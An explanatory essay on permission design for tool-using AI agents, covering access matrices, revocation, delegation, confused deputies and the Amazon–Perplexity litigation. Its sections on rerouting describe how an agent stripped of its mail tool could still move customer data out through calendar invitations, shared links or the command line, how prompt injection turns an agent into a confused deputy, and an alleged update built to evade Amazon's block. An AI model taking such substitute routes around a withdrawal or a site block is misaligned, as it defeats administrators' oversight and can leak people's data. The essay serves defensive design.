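# Permission design for tool-using AI agents when one resource is withdrawn

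## How an AI agent is given tools and permissions

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task for a person by repeatedly calling other software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to know what recent emails say about an event. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the matching messages, writes a summary and saves it to a file. Each step depends on a permission, which is a directly held right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a particular mailbox or writing files in a particular folder. Permission design means deciding which permissions an agent should hold, for how long, and which part of the system checks them.

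An administrator may take away an agent's permission by switching off a mail sender, canceling a password or blocking a website. The agent still has its task, and it may have other permissions that let it reach the same result. Whether removing one permission prevents that result depends on how agents get permissions and on what the checks examine.

### How a call reaches a service

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. To act, it calls tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a mail sender, a database query or a command line. The software around the model, called the harness, offers it the tools, carries out the calls and returns the results. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the form of their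 inputs and outputs, and the model determines when to call them but never runs anything itself.

OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the same cycle with a weather tool. The harness sends the model a user's question about the weather in Paris and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The model returns a structured call that contains the tool's name and the argument "Paris". The harness uses that argument to run the code that looks up the temperature, then sends the model the result along with the conversation so far. The model either writes its answer or calls another tool, and the cycle repeats until it makes no more calls. A refund would follow the same steps and the model's output would have the same form, so the only difference is that the code behind the refund tool moves money.

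An operation is a call to a tool with specific arguments. A payment tool's operations include "transfer $100 to Bob" and "transfer $9,000 to Carol". The developer decides how many operations a tool allows. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. For example, a refund tool can take no arguments if the application's code supplies the order number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also narrows the permission, because the model can then refund only that order.

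The developer does not always control the harness. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and the calls have usually already run by the time the developer's application receives a record of them. Adding a check to the application therefore does not let the developer inspect every call to these tools before it takes effect.

Most of the resources that an agent uses belong to another service, which requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, to show that the caller may make the request. Many agents now reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces one request through the protocol, in which a user asks a desktop assistant to fetch a board presentation from the company's file store. The assistant's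 first request carries no token, so the file store rejects it with the web status code 401 ("unauthorized") and a pointer that leads to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The assistant sends the user there to log in and consent. The authorization server then issues an access token that works only at this file store and covers a stated scope, such as reading files. The assistant repeats its request with the token attached, and the file store checks the token before returning the document.

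The Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization* specification (2026) requires the client to attach an access token to every request and the server to validate it. If a valid token does not cover the operation, the server should return the code 403 ("forbidden") and name the missing scope, and the client can then request a token that includes it. This mechanism is optional and covers only connections over the web. Tools that run as local programs alongside the harness take their credentials from the environment, meaning the keys and settings the machine makes available to them. A command that an agent runs on the same machine can often read those keys too, even if nobody meant to give them to the agent.

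The service's check is also limited, because a valid token shows only that the user once granted a scope, not that the user wants this particular call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that four separate parties may be involved in one call: the model that chose the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. The user consents once, when the authorization server issues the token. As Dissanayaka notes, the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured.

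### The access matrix and three design principles

Such checks are generally called access control. Surapani and colleagues distinguish access control from authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines whether policy allows the requested action. They define access control as the model and mechanism that express and enforce the decision.

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out the model on which the later theory builds, the access matrix. It records who may do what to which object. Let *D* be the set of domains, meaning the users or programs that can hold access, and let *X* be the set of objects that need protection. The matrix *A* has one row for each domain and one column for each object, and the cell *A*[*d*, *x*] contains the kinds of access that domain *d* has to object *x*, such as "read" or "write". The rule for a request is then short:

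*d* may perform an operation of kind *a* on *x* exactly when *a* is in *A*[*d*, *x*].

In Lampson's illustration, one domain owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other domains the right to read it. When a domain tries to read a file, the program that manages files checks the matrix cell for that domain and file and refuses if "read" is missing. Since most cells of a real matrix are empty, systems store only the filled ones. They can store them with the holder, as a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that prove the right to access an object, or with the object, as an access control list. An access token resembles a capability, and the names of the people who can open a shared document form an access control list. An owner can end someone's access by deleting their name from the list, but a capability already issued keeps working until it expires or the service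 starts rejecting it.

Under a convention called default deny, the system refuses every request that no entry permits, so an empty cell permits nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) explained the reasoning for this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where it is one of eight design principles. They drew the principles from experience because nobody had a method for building large systems without flaws. Three of the eight matter most for agents.

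Default deny is based on the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas an error in one that excludes access tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, if the author of a list of forbidden websites forgets one, that site stays open and nobody may notice.

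Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Reusing the result of an earlier check is therefore risky, because the permission may have changed. If a system saves time by storing the answer "yes, this program may read the file", it must update that answer when the permission changes, or the program may still be able to read the file after losing permission.

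Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also gives privileged programs fewer ways to interact, and when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

Saltzer and Schroeder treated these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The aim of a secure system, to prevent all unauthorized use, is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder also acknowledged that they concentrated on direct access, in which a program reads the protected data itself, and largely set aside indirect access, as when a program asks a database for the average of numbers that it may not read individually.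 They saw no conceptual reason to separate the two, although the mechanisms usually differ. A cell in the matrix likewise records a permission but not the holder's authority, which is everything the holder can bring about with its permissions, including through other programs and agents.

### What changes when the program is an agent

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job needs, which is often possible for ordinary software. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance and the user can see them at installation. An analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such fixed program to read, because it chooses its steps while running, based on the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls.

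Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a browser agent whose user asks it to post a comment saying the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right permissions would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read the page but no longer needs to write on it. Agents' tasks can also run for a long time and across several systems. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that they may need more privileges as new information becomes available. An administrator who cannot predict the steps is tempted to grant broad permissions at the start.

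The tools are often general. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for tools that run shell commands, edit files, and control a desktop or a browser. It has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with these exact definitions and reports that the models call them more reliably than equivalent custom tools, which gives developers a practical reason to adopt them. In an access matrix, a command line has a single entry, "run", but a program started from it can copy files, compress them, contact a server, or write and run another program. That entry covers more operations than anyone could list, so it is a poor guide to what its holder can do.

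When an agent uses a browser, the model sends clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish a click that opens a page from one that publishes it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules at this level are brittle, while software may have nowhere in the system to enforce much higher-level rules, such as "do not disclose anything confidential".

An instruction telling the model what to avoid works only with some probability, which depends on the input and the context. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a checker that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time and observe that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, there would be a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one in a hundred got through. Instructions may still be useful, but they do not meet the standard of complete mediation, under which a check outside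 the model applies the same rule to every call.

### The office agent

For example, an agent might read a company's customer records to prepare a weekly sales report. The company has also given it five other tools because they are useful in an office. The agent's row in the access matrix has six entries, each with a letter.

| Letter | Object | What the agent may do | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
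| *r* | Customer records | Read them | Unchanged |
| *m* | Mail service | Send mail | Removed |
| *c* | Calendar | Create invitations | Unchanged |
| *d* | Shared documents | Edit them | Unchanged |
| *s* | Document sharing | Share documents by link | Unchanged |
| *w* | Command line | Run commands with network access | Unchanged |

Somebody then suspects that customer data has leaked to an outsider, so an administrator withdraws *m*. The agent's permissions shrink from {*r*, *m*, *c*, *d*, *s*, *w*} to {*r*, *c*, *d*, *s*, *w*}. Its task stays the same, and the sales report is due at the end of the week.

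The administrator can withdraw the mail sender at several points along the path of a call. If the administrator deletes it from the list of tools, the model no longer receives its definition and may have no sign that it ever existed. The harness can instead keep the tool on the list and reject each call, with or without an explanation. Or the administrator can revoke the token at the mail service. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server returns the same code, 401, for invalid and expired tokens, so the code alone does not show whether someone revoked the token or it expired.

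It is also hard to decide when a revocation should take effect. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed an owner who revokes access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may badly disrupt the work. The office agent could be halfway through mailing the report when the administrator revokes access.

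Suppose the withdrawal works as well as it can. The cell for the mail service is empty, the system denies by default, and the mail service checks every request, so no call to the mail sender succeeds. The agent can still read every customer record, and it still holds *c*, *d*, *s* and *w*. The administrator may have meant only to stop the use of mail, or may have meant to keep customer data from leaving the company by any means. Whichever the administrator meant to forbid, the withdrawal prevents only the use of the mail sender.

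## What the withdrawal of a resource forbids

A withdrawal is any change after which an agent can no longer use a resource it had or expected to have. If the office agent tries to mail its sales report and the call fails, an administrator may have decided to stop it, or a server may have crashed. What the agent should do next depends on which happened.

### Four causes of a failed call

| Cause | In the office | Who decided what | What the agent may receive |
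|---|---|---|---|
| Permission never granted | The task mentions mail, but nobody gave the agent a mail permission | Perhaps nobody considered it | "Forbidden" (403) or "unknown tool" |
| Permission revoked | The administrator cancels the mail token | Somebody decided that the agent should stop using mail | "Unauthorized" (401) |
| One call refused | The agent may send mail, but a rule rejects messages to outside addresses | Somebody wrote a rule that covers this operation | "Forbidden" (403) |
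| Fault | The login system fails to renew the token overnight | Nobody decided anything | "Unauthorized" (401) or a timeout |

The same error message can have different causes. Like a 401, a 403 is ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent lacks the permission altogether or that a rule rejected one message. Web standards also let a server answer "not found" (404) to hide that something exists, so a prohibition can look like a missing file. Some harnesses shorten every error to a line such as "tool call failed" before the model receives it, which makes all four cases look the same.

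Shopping agents run into this problem on ordinary websites, where the user sees an assistant that cannot finish the job, whether or not the site meant to block it. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes how sites have blocked Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which can browse shops and fill carts. Amazon blocks Muse on purpose. Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners, says it did not intend to stop Muse, but its checks for human visitors did. The property site Zillow acknowledges that its defenses against automated copying sometimes block agents it permits.

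### What a revocation leaves behind

Revoking a permission affects future requests but does not undo what the agent did while it held the permission. The office agent may have saved a copy of its mail token in a script, and the copy works until the mail service rejects it. The customer records it has read remain in the conversation and in its drafts. It may also have given the right to send mail to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task.

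Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, described a system in which the creator of a table can grant other users rights over it and let them grant those rights in turn. Revocation is recursive, so withdrawing a grant also withdraws the grants that depended on it. The system records the time of each grant. A grant stands if the user who made it had created the table, or had already received the right and permission to pass it on through a grant that still stands.

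For example, Ana creates a table and gives Ben and Dan the right to read it and to pass that right on. Ben gives the same right to Cleo. Later, Dan also gives it to Ben. If Ana revokes her grant to Ben, Ben can still read the table because of Dan's grant. Cleo cannot, because Ana's grant was Ben's only source of the right when he gave it to her. Tracking the order of grants also stops users from preserving each other's rights after a revocation. If Cleo had granted the right back to Ben and the system ignored that order, their grants would appear to support each other even after Ana's revocation.

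Lecture slides from Purdue University, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, describe this mechanism as essentially unchanged in today's databases. However, cascading revocation can remove too much access. If a manager changes jobs and loses her access, the staff she authorized lose theirs too, even if they still need it. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) therefore added a form of revocation that does not cascade. For a sub-agent, cascading is usually better, because the sub-agent held the right only to help with its parent's task.

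Recursive revocation needs a record of every grant, but capabilities, the unforgeable tickets introduced earlier, can pass from holder to holder without one. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (1974) examined this conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later. In the classical solution, the owner hands out access to an intermediary that forwards requests to the real object, and the owner can turn the intermediary off. Every copy of the capability leads to the same intermediary, so turning it off disables them all, and the owner doesn't need to know who holds them.

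Some theorists nonetheless concluded that capability systems could not enforce revocation. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that these theorists reached this conclusion because they considered only who holds access to what, and left out the programs placed between a holder and an object, such as the go-between.

In the office, the intermediary could be a gateway that stores the real mail token and forwards the agent's messages, so the agent could not use its command line to copy the token. This works only if the agent has no direct path to the mail service. If several agents share a gateway, switching it off stops all of them from sending mail through it. Neither an intermediary nor recursive revocation can retrieve the customer records that the agent has already read.

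### Delegation between agents

When agents hand work to other agents, the chain of grants can grow and change within minutes. Services commonly issue access tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed after the service issues it, and that a chain of agents would need several tokens nested inside each other. They propose recording each delegation as a link in a graph, which the authorization system consults at every request. An agent *a* gets permission *r* on object *o* only if some human *u* meets three conditions:

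- *u* holds *r* on *o*.
- A chain of currently valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*.
- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*, such as a department's files.

In Ibrahim and Li's example, a developer named Alice delegates to a planning agent until a set time. The planner passes the right to read design documents to one sub-agent and the right to change the code to another. When Alice's delegation expires, both chains break and both sub-agents fail their next check, without anyone having to find the sub-agents' tokens. Ibrahim and Li prove more generally that the system denies a request if no human meets all three conditions after a change.

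A delegation can also carry conditions, such as a network location or a limit on how many times agents may pass it on. Each step should narrow what the next agent may do, a property called attenuation. Ibrahim and Li let each application's designers define "narrower" because the definition depends on the subject matter. For instance, no general rule determines whether "edit the budget" is narrower than "read all finance files".

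This proposal resembles recursive revocation in that access survives if it has another source. If Alice's colleague has also delegated to the planner, cutting Alice's link may not change the planner's access. The proposal also resembles Redell's intermediary in that every request must pass through the check. In tests on synthetic data with up to about 786,000 recorded relations, half of the checks took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest models, the average check took about twice as long as in the same models without agents. The tests only added delegations, so they did not measure how quickly the system handles a removal.

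The guarantee covers one permission on one object. It can ensure that the office agent and all its sub-agents lose access to the mail sender together, but it does not determine whether they may send the same content through the calendar.

### Two readings of a withdrawal

On the *resource reading*, a withdrawal forbids only the use of the withdrawn resource. The office agent must not use the mail sender, but it may use its other permissions as before. On the *result reading*, the withdrawal forbids the result the resource would have produced, whichever tool the agent uses.

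A route is a set of permissions that together suffice to bring about a result. Let *p* be the withdrawn permission and *g* the result. The resource reading rules out the routes to *g* that contain *p*, while the result reading rules out every route to *g*. The two readings differ on the routes that reach *g* without *p*, which are the routes an agent looks for when a call fails.

The result reading is incomplete until somebody specifies *g*, the result to be prevented. When the office agent mails its report, a message passes through the mail server, the sales manager receives the figures, and customer data may reach somebody outside the company. All three can result from the same call, so removing the mail permission does not show which one the administrator wanted to prevent.

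Suppose the administrator has switched off the mail server for repair. Nobody objects to the sales manager getting the report, so the agent can put it in a shared folder she already uses. The resource reading is correct here, and abandoning the report would be unhelpful.

Now suppose the administrator removed the mail sender because customer data must not leave the company. If the agent pastes customer records into a calendar invitation and sends it to an outside address, it obeys the resource reading but defeats the purpose of the withdrawal. The result reading is correct, but it does not forbid everything the agent might have done by mail. The agent can still deliver the report to the sales manager through the shared folder, because the data stays inside the company.

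A spending budget shows the same difference. Say the company gives the agent $200 to buy market data for the report, and the agent spends it all. Nobody revoked anything, but the limit was deliberate, so the budget forbids further spending by any route. It does not forbid obtaining the figures. Charging the next purchase to another department's account would make the company spend more than it meant to, while using a free public source would not.

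Other limits apply only to the use of a single service. A search service may allow 1,000 free queries a month to protect its own computers. Using a second service after the thousandth query adds no load to the first. This kind of limit and a cap on the company's total spending may both produce the message "limit exceeded".

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

When a website blocks agents, the user may still consent to the agent's actions. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over such a case since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating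 the site.

Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon told Perplexity not to deploy Comet's agent in the store. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, according to the complaint, Perplexity released an update designed to evade the barrier.

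If the allegation is true, the update went against both readings of the withdrawal, because Comet returned to the accounts that Amazon had closed to it, which even the narrow resource reading forbids. An agent that bought the same product at another shop would also be rerouting, but without using Amazon at all. Amazon's intention was clear, since Amazon says it had told Perplexity what it prohibited. The dispute is about whether Amazon's prohibition overrides the user's consent.

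An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favored Amazon. According to a summary on Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, against Perplexity. The law firm Cooley concluded in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account, even with the user's permission, if the site prohibits it. The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the order.

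On August 4, 2026, the appeals court overturned the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The court reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and that the user "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the court's conclusion legally and technically right.

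The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" under these laws and to the facts before it. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if contracts can forbid access too easily, people may incur liability by visiting a site without checking its terms. But he also notes that Amazon had clearly stated that it did not want these agents, and asks why the law should not support that wish.

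On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. On December 1, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

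The August ruling concerns who is responsible under two hacking laws and depends on how Comet connects to Amazon, so it does not establish that an agent may ignore a block whenever its user consents. The user can consent only on their own behalf, and the site can still object to the agent's presence. A cautious agent would therefore leave the site, tell the user why, and offer to look elsewhere.

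### When nobody gives a reason

Often the agent has no statement like Amazon's to rely on. Suppose the mail sender disappears from the office agent's tool list on Thursday without explanation, and the report is due on Friday. The agent can deliver the report another way by default, or it can stop and ask.

People expect a competent assistant to find another way when a printer breaks or a road is closed. Boundary-Bench, a test covered under "Restrictions on effects, whichever tool is used", includes tasks solved by a permitted second route. Somebody also granted the agent's remaining permissions, and under default deny, an administrator who wants to stop document sharing can remove the permission for it too. An agent that stopped at every failure would keep handing work back to its user, who might respond by granting it broader permissions from the start.

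The permissions that remain after a withdrawal are weak evidence that the administrator approves of using them as substitutes. The administrator may have granted document sharing before anyone suspected a leak, in which case the permission does not reflect a decision about the leak. To close every substitute, the administrator would have to list them all, and the command line alone offers too many to list. Any substitute the administrator forgets stays open, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of exclusions. An agent can also find a substitute within seconds, while the administrator is still working out what happened.

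A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the probability that the administrator meant to forbid the result. Let *b* be the benefit of rerouting if the administrator did not mean that, and *h* the harm if they did. Compared with stopping, rerouting is worthwhile on average only when

(1 − *q*)*b* > *qh*, which is the same as *q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

If delivering the report on time is worth 1 unit and a leak of customer data does 99 units of harm, the agent should reroute only if *q* is below 1%. If the substitute would instead put the report in a folder open only to colleagues who can already read the customer records, *h* is close to zero and rerouting makes sense at almost any *q*. The right response to a missing mail sender therefore depends on what the substitute would do.

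This favors a default that depends on the substitute. The agent can reroute when the substitute keeps the data among people who already have it, spends nothing extra and is easy to undo. It should ask first when the substitute would send data outside that group, spend money or do something irreversible. The weakness of this default is that the agent has to estimate *q* and *h* itself, often from an error message that fits all four causes of failure. Asking also delays the work and may make the report late if nobody can answer before the deadline, but a late report is usually easier to repair than a leak.

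### What information would settle the reading

A block on a website may come from a service provider's default setting rather than a decision by the site's owner. Engadget reports that since September 15, 2026, new websites using Cloudflare, a company that protects sites and manages their traffic, have blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements. Owners can change this setting, but an agent has no permission to go around the block even if the owner didn't choose it.

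The expected duration is also useful. "Back at 6 p.m." suggests a repair, whereas "until further notice" fits either a long repair or an investigation. The most useful information is what the withdrawal is meant to protect. When Amazon began blocking Muse in September 2026, users saw a notice that read, as Constantin quotes it, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The notice makes clear that Amazon objects to the agent, so users could solve the problem by placing the order by hand but not by switching to another agent tool. Users who encounter a test for human visitors, like the one at Walmart, get no such explanation.

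Even a stated reason can be too vague. "Security incident" makes a repair an unlikely explanation, but the office agent still can't tell whether the danger lies in the mail server, the agent's token or the customer data. "Customer data must not leave the company" rules out sending that data outside by calendar invitation or shared folder, although it mentions neither. The administrator who cancels a token usually knows the reason, but a status code has no room for it. The section "What an agent should do after a refusal" covers how to word such a message.

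## Why removing one permission can leave the result within reach

An administrator removes the office agent's mail sender to stop customer records from leaving the company. The agent can no longer call the mail sender, but it can still send the records out in a calendar invitation.

### Permission and authority

Miller's doctoral thesis on access control, *Robust Composition* (2006), explains this gap by distinguishing permission from authority. Permission covers only direct use of an object, while authority also covers what the holder can cause through other programs.

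In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob does not. However, Bob has permission to send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks for into the file. Bob can therefore decide what the file contains, so he has authority to write it even though his row in the access matrix has no entry for it. That authority depends on both permissions and on how Alice behaves. If she rejected any request to change somebody else's password, the permissions would stay the same but Bob's authority would shrink.

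To find out what the office agent can do, the administrator therefore needs to know both its permissions and how the calendar service handles an invitation that includes an outside guest.

Miller compares several ways to estimate what a program can reach. The exact answer is its *eventual authority*, EA, which depends on everything that the programs around it will do, so nobody can calculate it in general. An analyst can instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. A *topology-based* bound, TA, considers only who can contact whom and assumes that every program along the way passes on anything it can. A *behavior-based* bound, BA, also uses what the analyst knows about some of those programs. The three sets are nested:

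EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

If an effect lies outside BA or TA, it also lies outside EA, so the analyst can rule it out. The analyst can't rule out an effect by checking only current permissions, because that check misses indirect access.

| What the analyst checks | What it shows about the office agent after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Current permissions | The agent cannot send mail. The check misses the invitation. |
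| Topology-based bound | Data might leave through any service that can contact outsiders, including services that would never forward it. |
| Behavior-based bound | The calendar is a way out, unless the analyst knows that it rejects outside guests. |

Miller prefers the behavior-based bound because the topology-based one rejects too many acceptable arrangements. For an AI agent, the analyst can apply the behavior-based bound to the services but hardly to the model. The code of a calendar service may show that it always rejects outside guests, but nobody can tell from inspecting a language model which calls it will make. A cautious analyst therefore relies on the known behavior of the services and assumes that the agent may make any call its permissions allow. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority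 and these bounds for a small programming language.

### The confused deputy

A program can lend its rights to someone without any sign that it is doing so, unlike Alice, who knows that she is writing on Bob's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a license to write files there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system found that the compiler had a license for that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

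Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot reject everything in its own directory either, since some users may legitimately write there. If it rejects only the billing file, somebody has to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appears. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

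The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and couldn't keep them apart. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and proves the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it just by knowing its name.

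An AI agent can be a confused deputy too. Surapani and colleagues describe the problem as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have for that operation. Suppose an outsider emails the company a message worded as an instruction to send back the customer list, an attack called prompt injection. The outsider has no right to the records, but the agent does, and if it follows the message, it uses its rights on the outsider's behalf. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, show that one agent's message can likewise get a second agent to use rights the first lacks.

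Capabilities would help the office agent in some cases. If the calendar tool accepted only a handle for a particular colleague's calendar, the agent could not invite an outsider by typing an address. But Hardy's remedy separates rights that come from different sources, and the office agent's rights all come from the company. When it reads the records and then sends an invitation, it uses each permission as allowed and has no second authority to confuse with the first. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they describe as the first formal definition, for a programming language, of freedom from confused deputy attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted inputs can influence trusted data, not whether private data can reach an outsider.

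### The routes in the office

Before the withdrawal, the office agent has four routes to the result "customer data leaves the company".

| Route | How the data leaves |
|---|---|
| {*r*, *m*} | The agent reads the records and mails them to an outsider. |
| {*r*, *c*} | The agent reads the records and puts them in an invitation to an outside guest. |
| {*r*, *d*, *s*} | The agent copies the records into a shared document and creates a link that anyone can open. |
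| {*r*, *w*} | The agent reads the records and runs a command that uploads them to an outside server. |

The route through documents needs three permissions, including editing and sharing. Without permission to share, the agent can make a copy that only colleagues can open. If it can share but not edit, it can expose only existing documents. Neither permission looks dangerous on its own, so an administrator who reviews the tools one at a time may approve both.

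Removing *m* closes the mail route but leaves {*r*, *c*}, {*r*, *d*, *s*} and {*r*, *w*} open. Splitting the permissions between two agents may not help. Ji and colleagues describe an attack on phones in which an app that can read a user's mail credentials passes them to an app that can use the internet. Similarly, an office agent that can read the records could pass them to one that can send invitations, so the route stays open as long as the two agents can exchange messages.

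To prevent the result, the administrator has to break every route. Call the routes *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ and let *H* be the set of permissions to remove. The removal closes every route exactly when *H* contains at least one permission from each:

*H* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*.

Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. It is minimal if putting back any one of its permissions would reopen a route. The office has few enough routes to find the minimal sets by hand:

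- If *H* contains *r*, it already hits all four routes, so {*r*} is minimal.
- If *H* does not contain *r*, it must contain *m*, *c* and *w*, since each of these is the only other permission in its route. It must also contain either *d* or *s*, to close the route through documents. This gives {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*} and {*m*, *c*, *w*, *s*}.

Each of the three sets closes all four routes, but they interfere with different parts of the agent's ordinary work.

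| Permissions removed | What the agent can still do | What happens to the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| {*r*} | Send mail and invitations, edit and share documents, run commands | The agent cannot write it, because it cannot read the records. |
| {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*} | Read records, share existing documents | The agent can write it only in its reply to the user. |
| {*m*, *c*, *w*, *s*} | Read records, edit documents | The agent can save it in a folder that the sales manager already uses. |

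For the sales report alone, {*m*, *c*, *w*, *s*} is the best set to remove, even though it contains four permissions and {*r*} contains only one. To choose a set for all the agent's work, the company would have to estimate how much it would lose by removing each permission. Suppose it would lose 10 hours of work a week without *r*, 2 without *m*, 1 without *c*, 4 without *d*, 1 without *s* and 5 without *w*. Then it would lose 10 hours by removing {*r*}, 12 by removing {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*} and 9 by removing {*m*, *c*, *w*, *s*}. If the command line (*w*) saved 7 hours instead of 5, removing the last set would lose 11 hours, and removing *r* would lose the least.

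Adding up the hours is only an approximation, because permissions can also replace each other in legitimate work. Losing mail access hinders the agent little while it can still put files in shared folders, but more once it has lost access to those too.

Finding the smallest or lowest-weight hitting set is hard in general. If every route had exactly two permissions, one could draw each permission as a point and each route as a line between two points, and the task would be to choose the fewest points that touch every line. This is vertex cover, an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Trying every combination takes 64 checks for the office agent's six permissions but more than 10¹⁸ for sixty. Listing all the minimal sets can also be impractical, since twenty routes of two permissions each, with no permission shared between routes, have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576,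 minimal sets.

This difficulty may matter less in practice, because real systems often have a permission that appears in many routes, as *r* does here, and software can solve many hitting-set problems of moderate size. A more serious problem is that the calculation takes the list of routes as given.

### When the list of routes is incomplete

Even if removing a set of permissions closes every listed route, an unlisted one may remain open. Three ordinary facts about the office would each add routes to the list.

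| Fact that the administrator overlooked | Routes it adds | Minimal sets that close every route |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | {*r*}; {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*}; {*m*, *c*, *w*, *s*} |
| An outside consultant can already open one of the shared documents | {*r*, *d*} | {*r*}; {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*} |
| The agent has already read the records, and they are still in its conversation | {*m*}, {*c*}, {*d*, *s*}, {*w*} | {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*}; {*m*, *c*, *w*, *s*} |
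| The machine where the agent runs commands stores a password for the customer database | {*w*} | {*r*, *w*}; {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*}; {*m*, *c*, *w*, *s*} |

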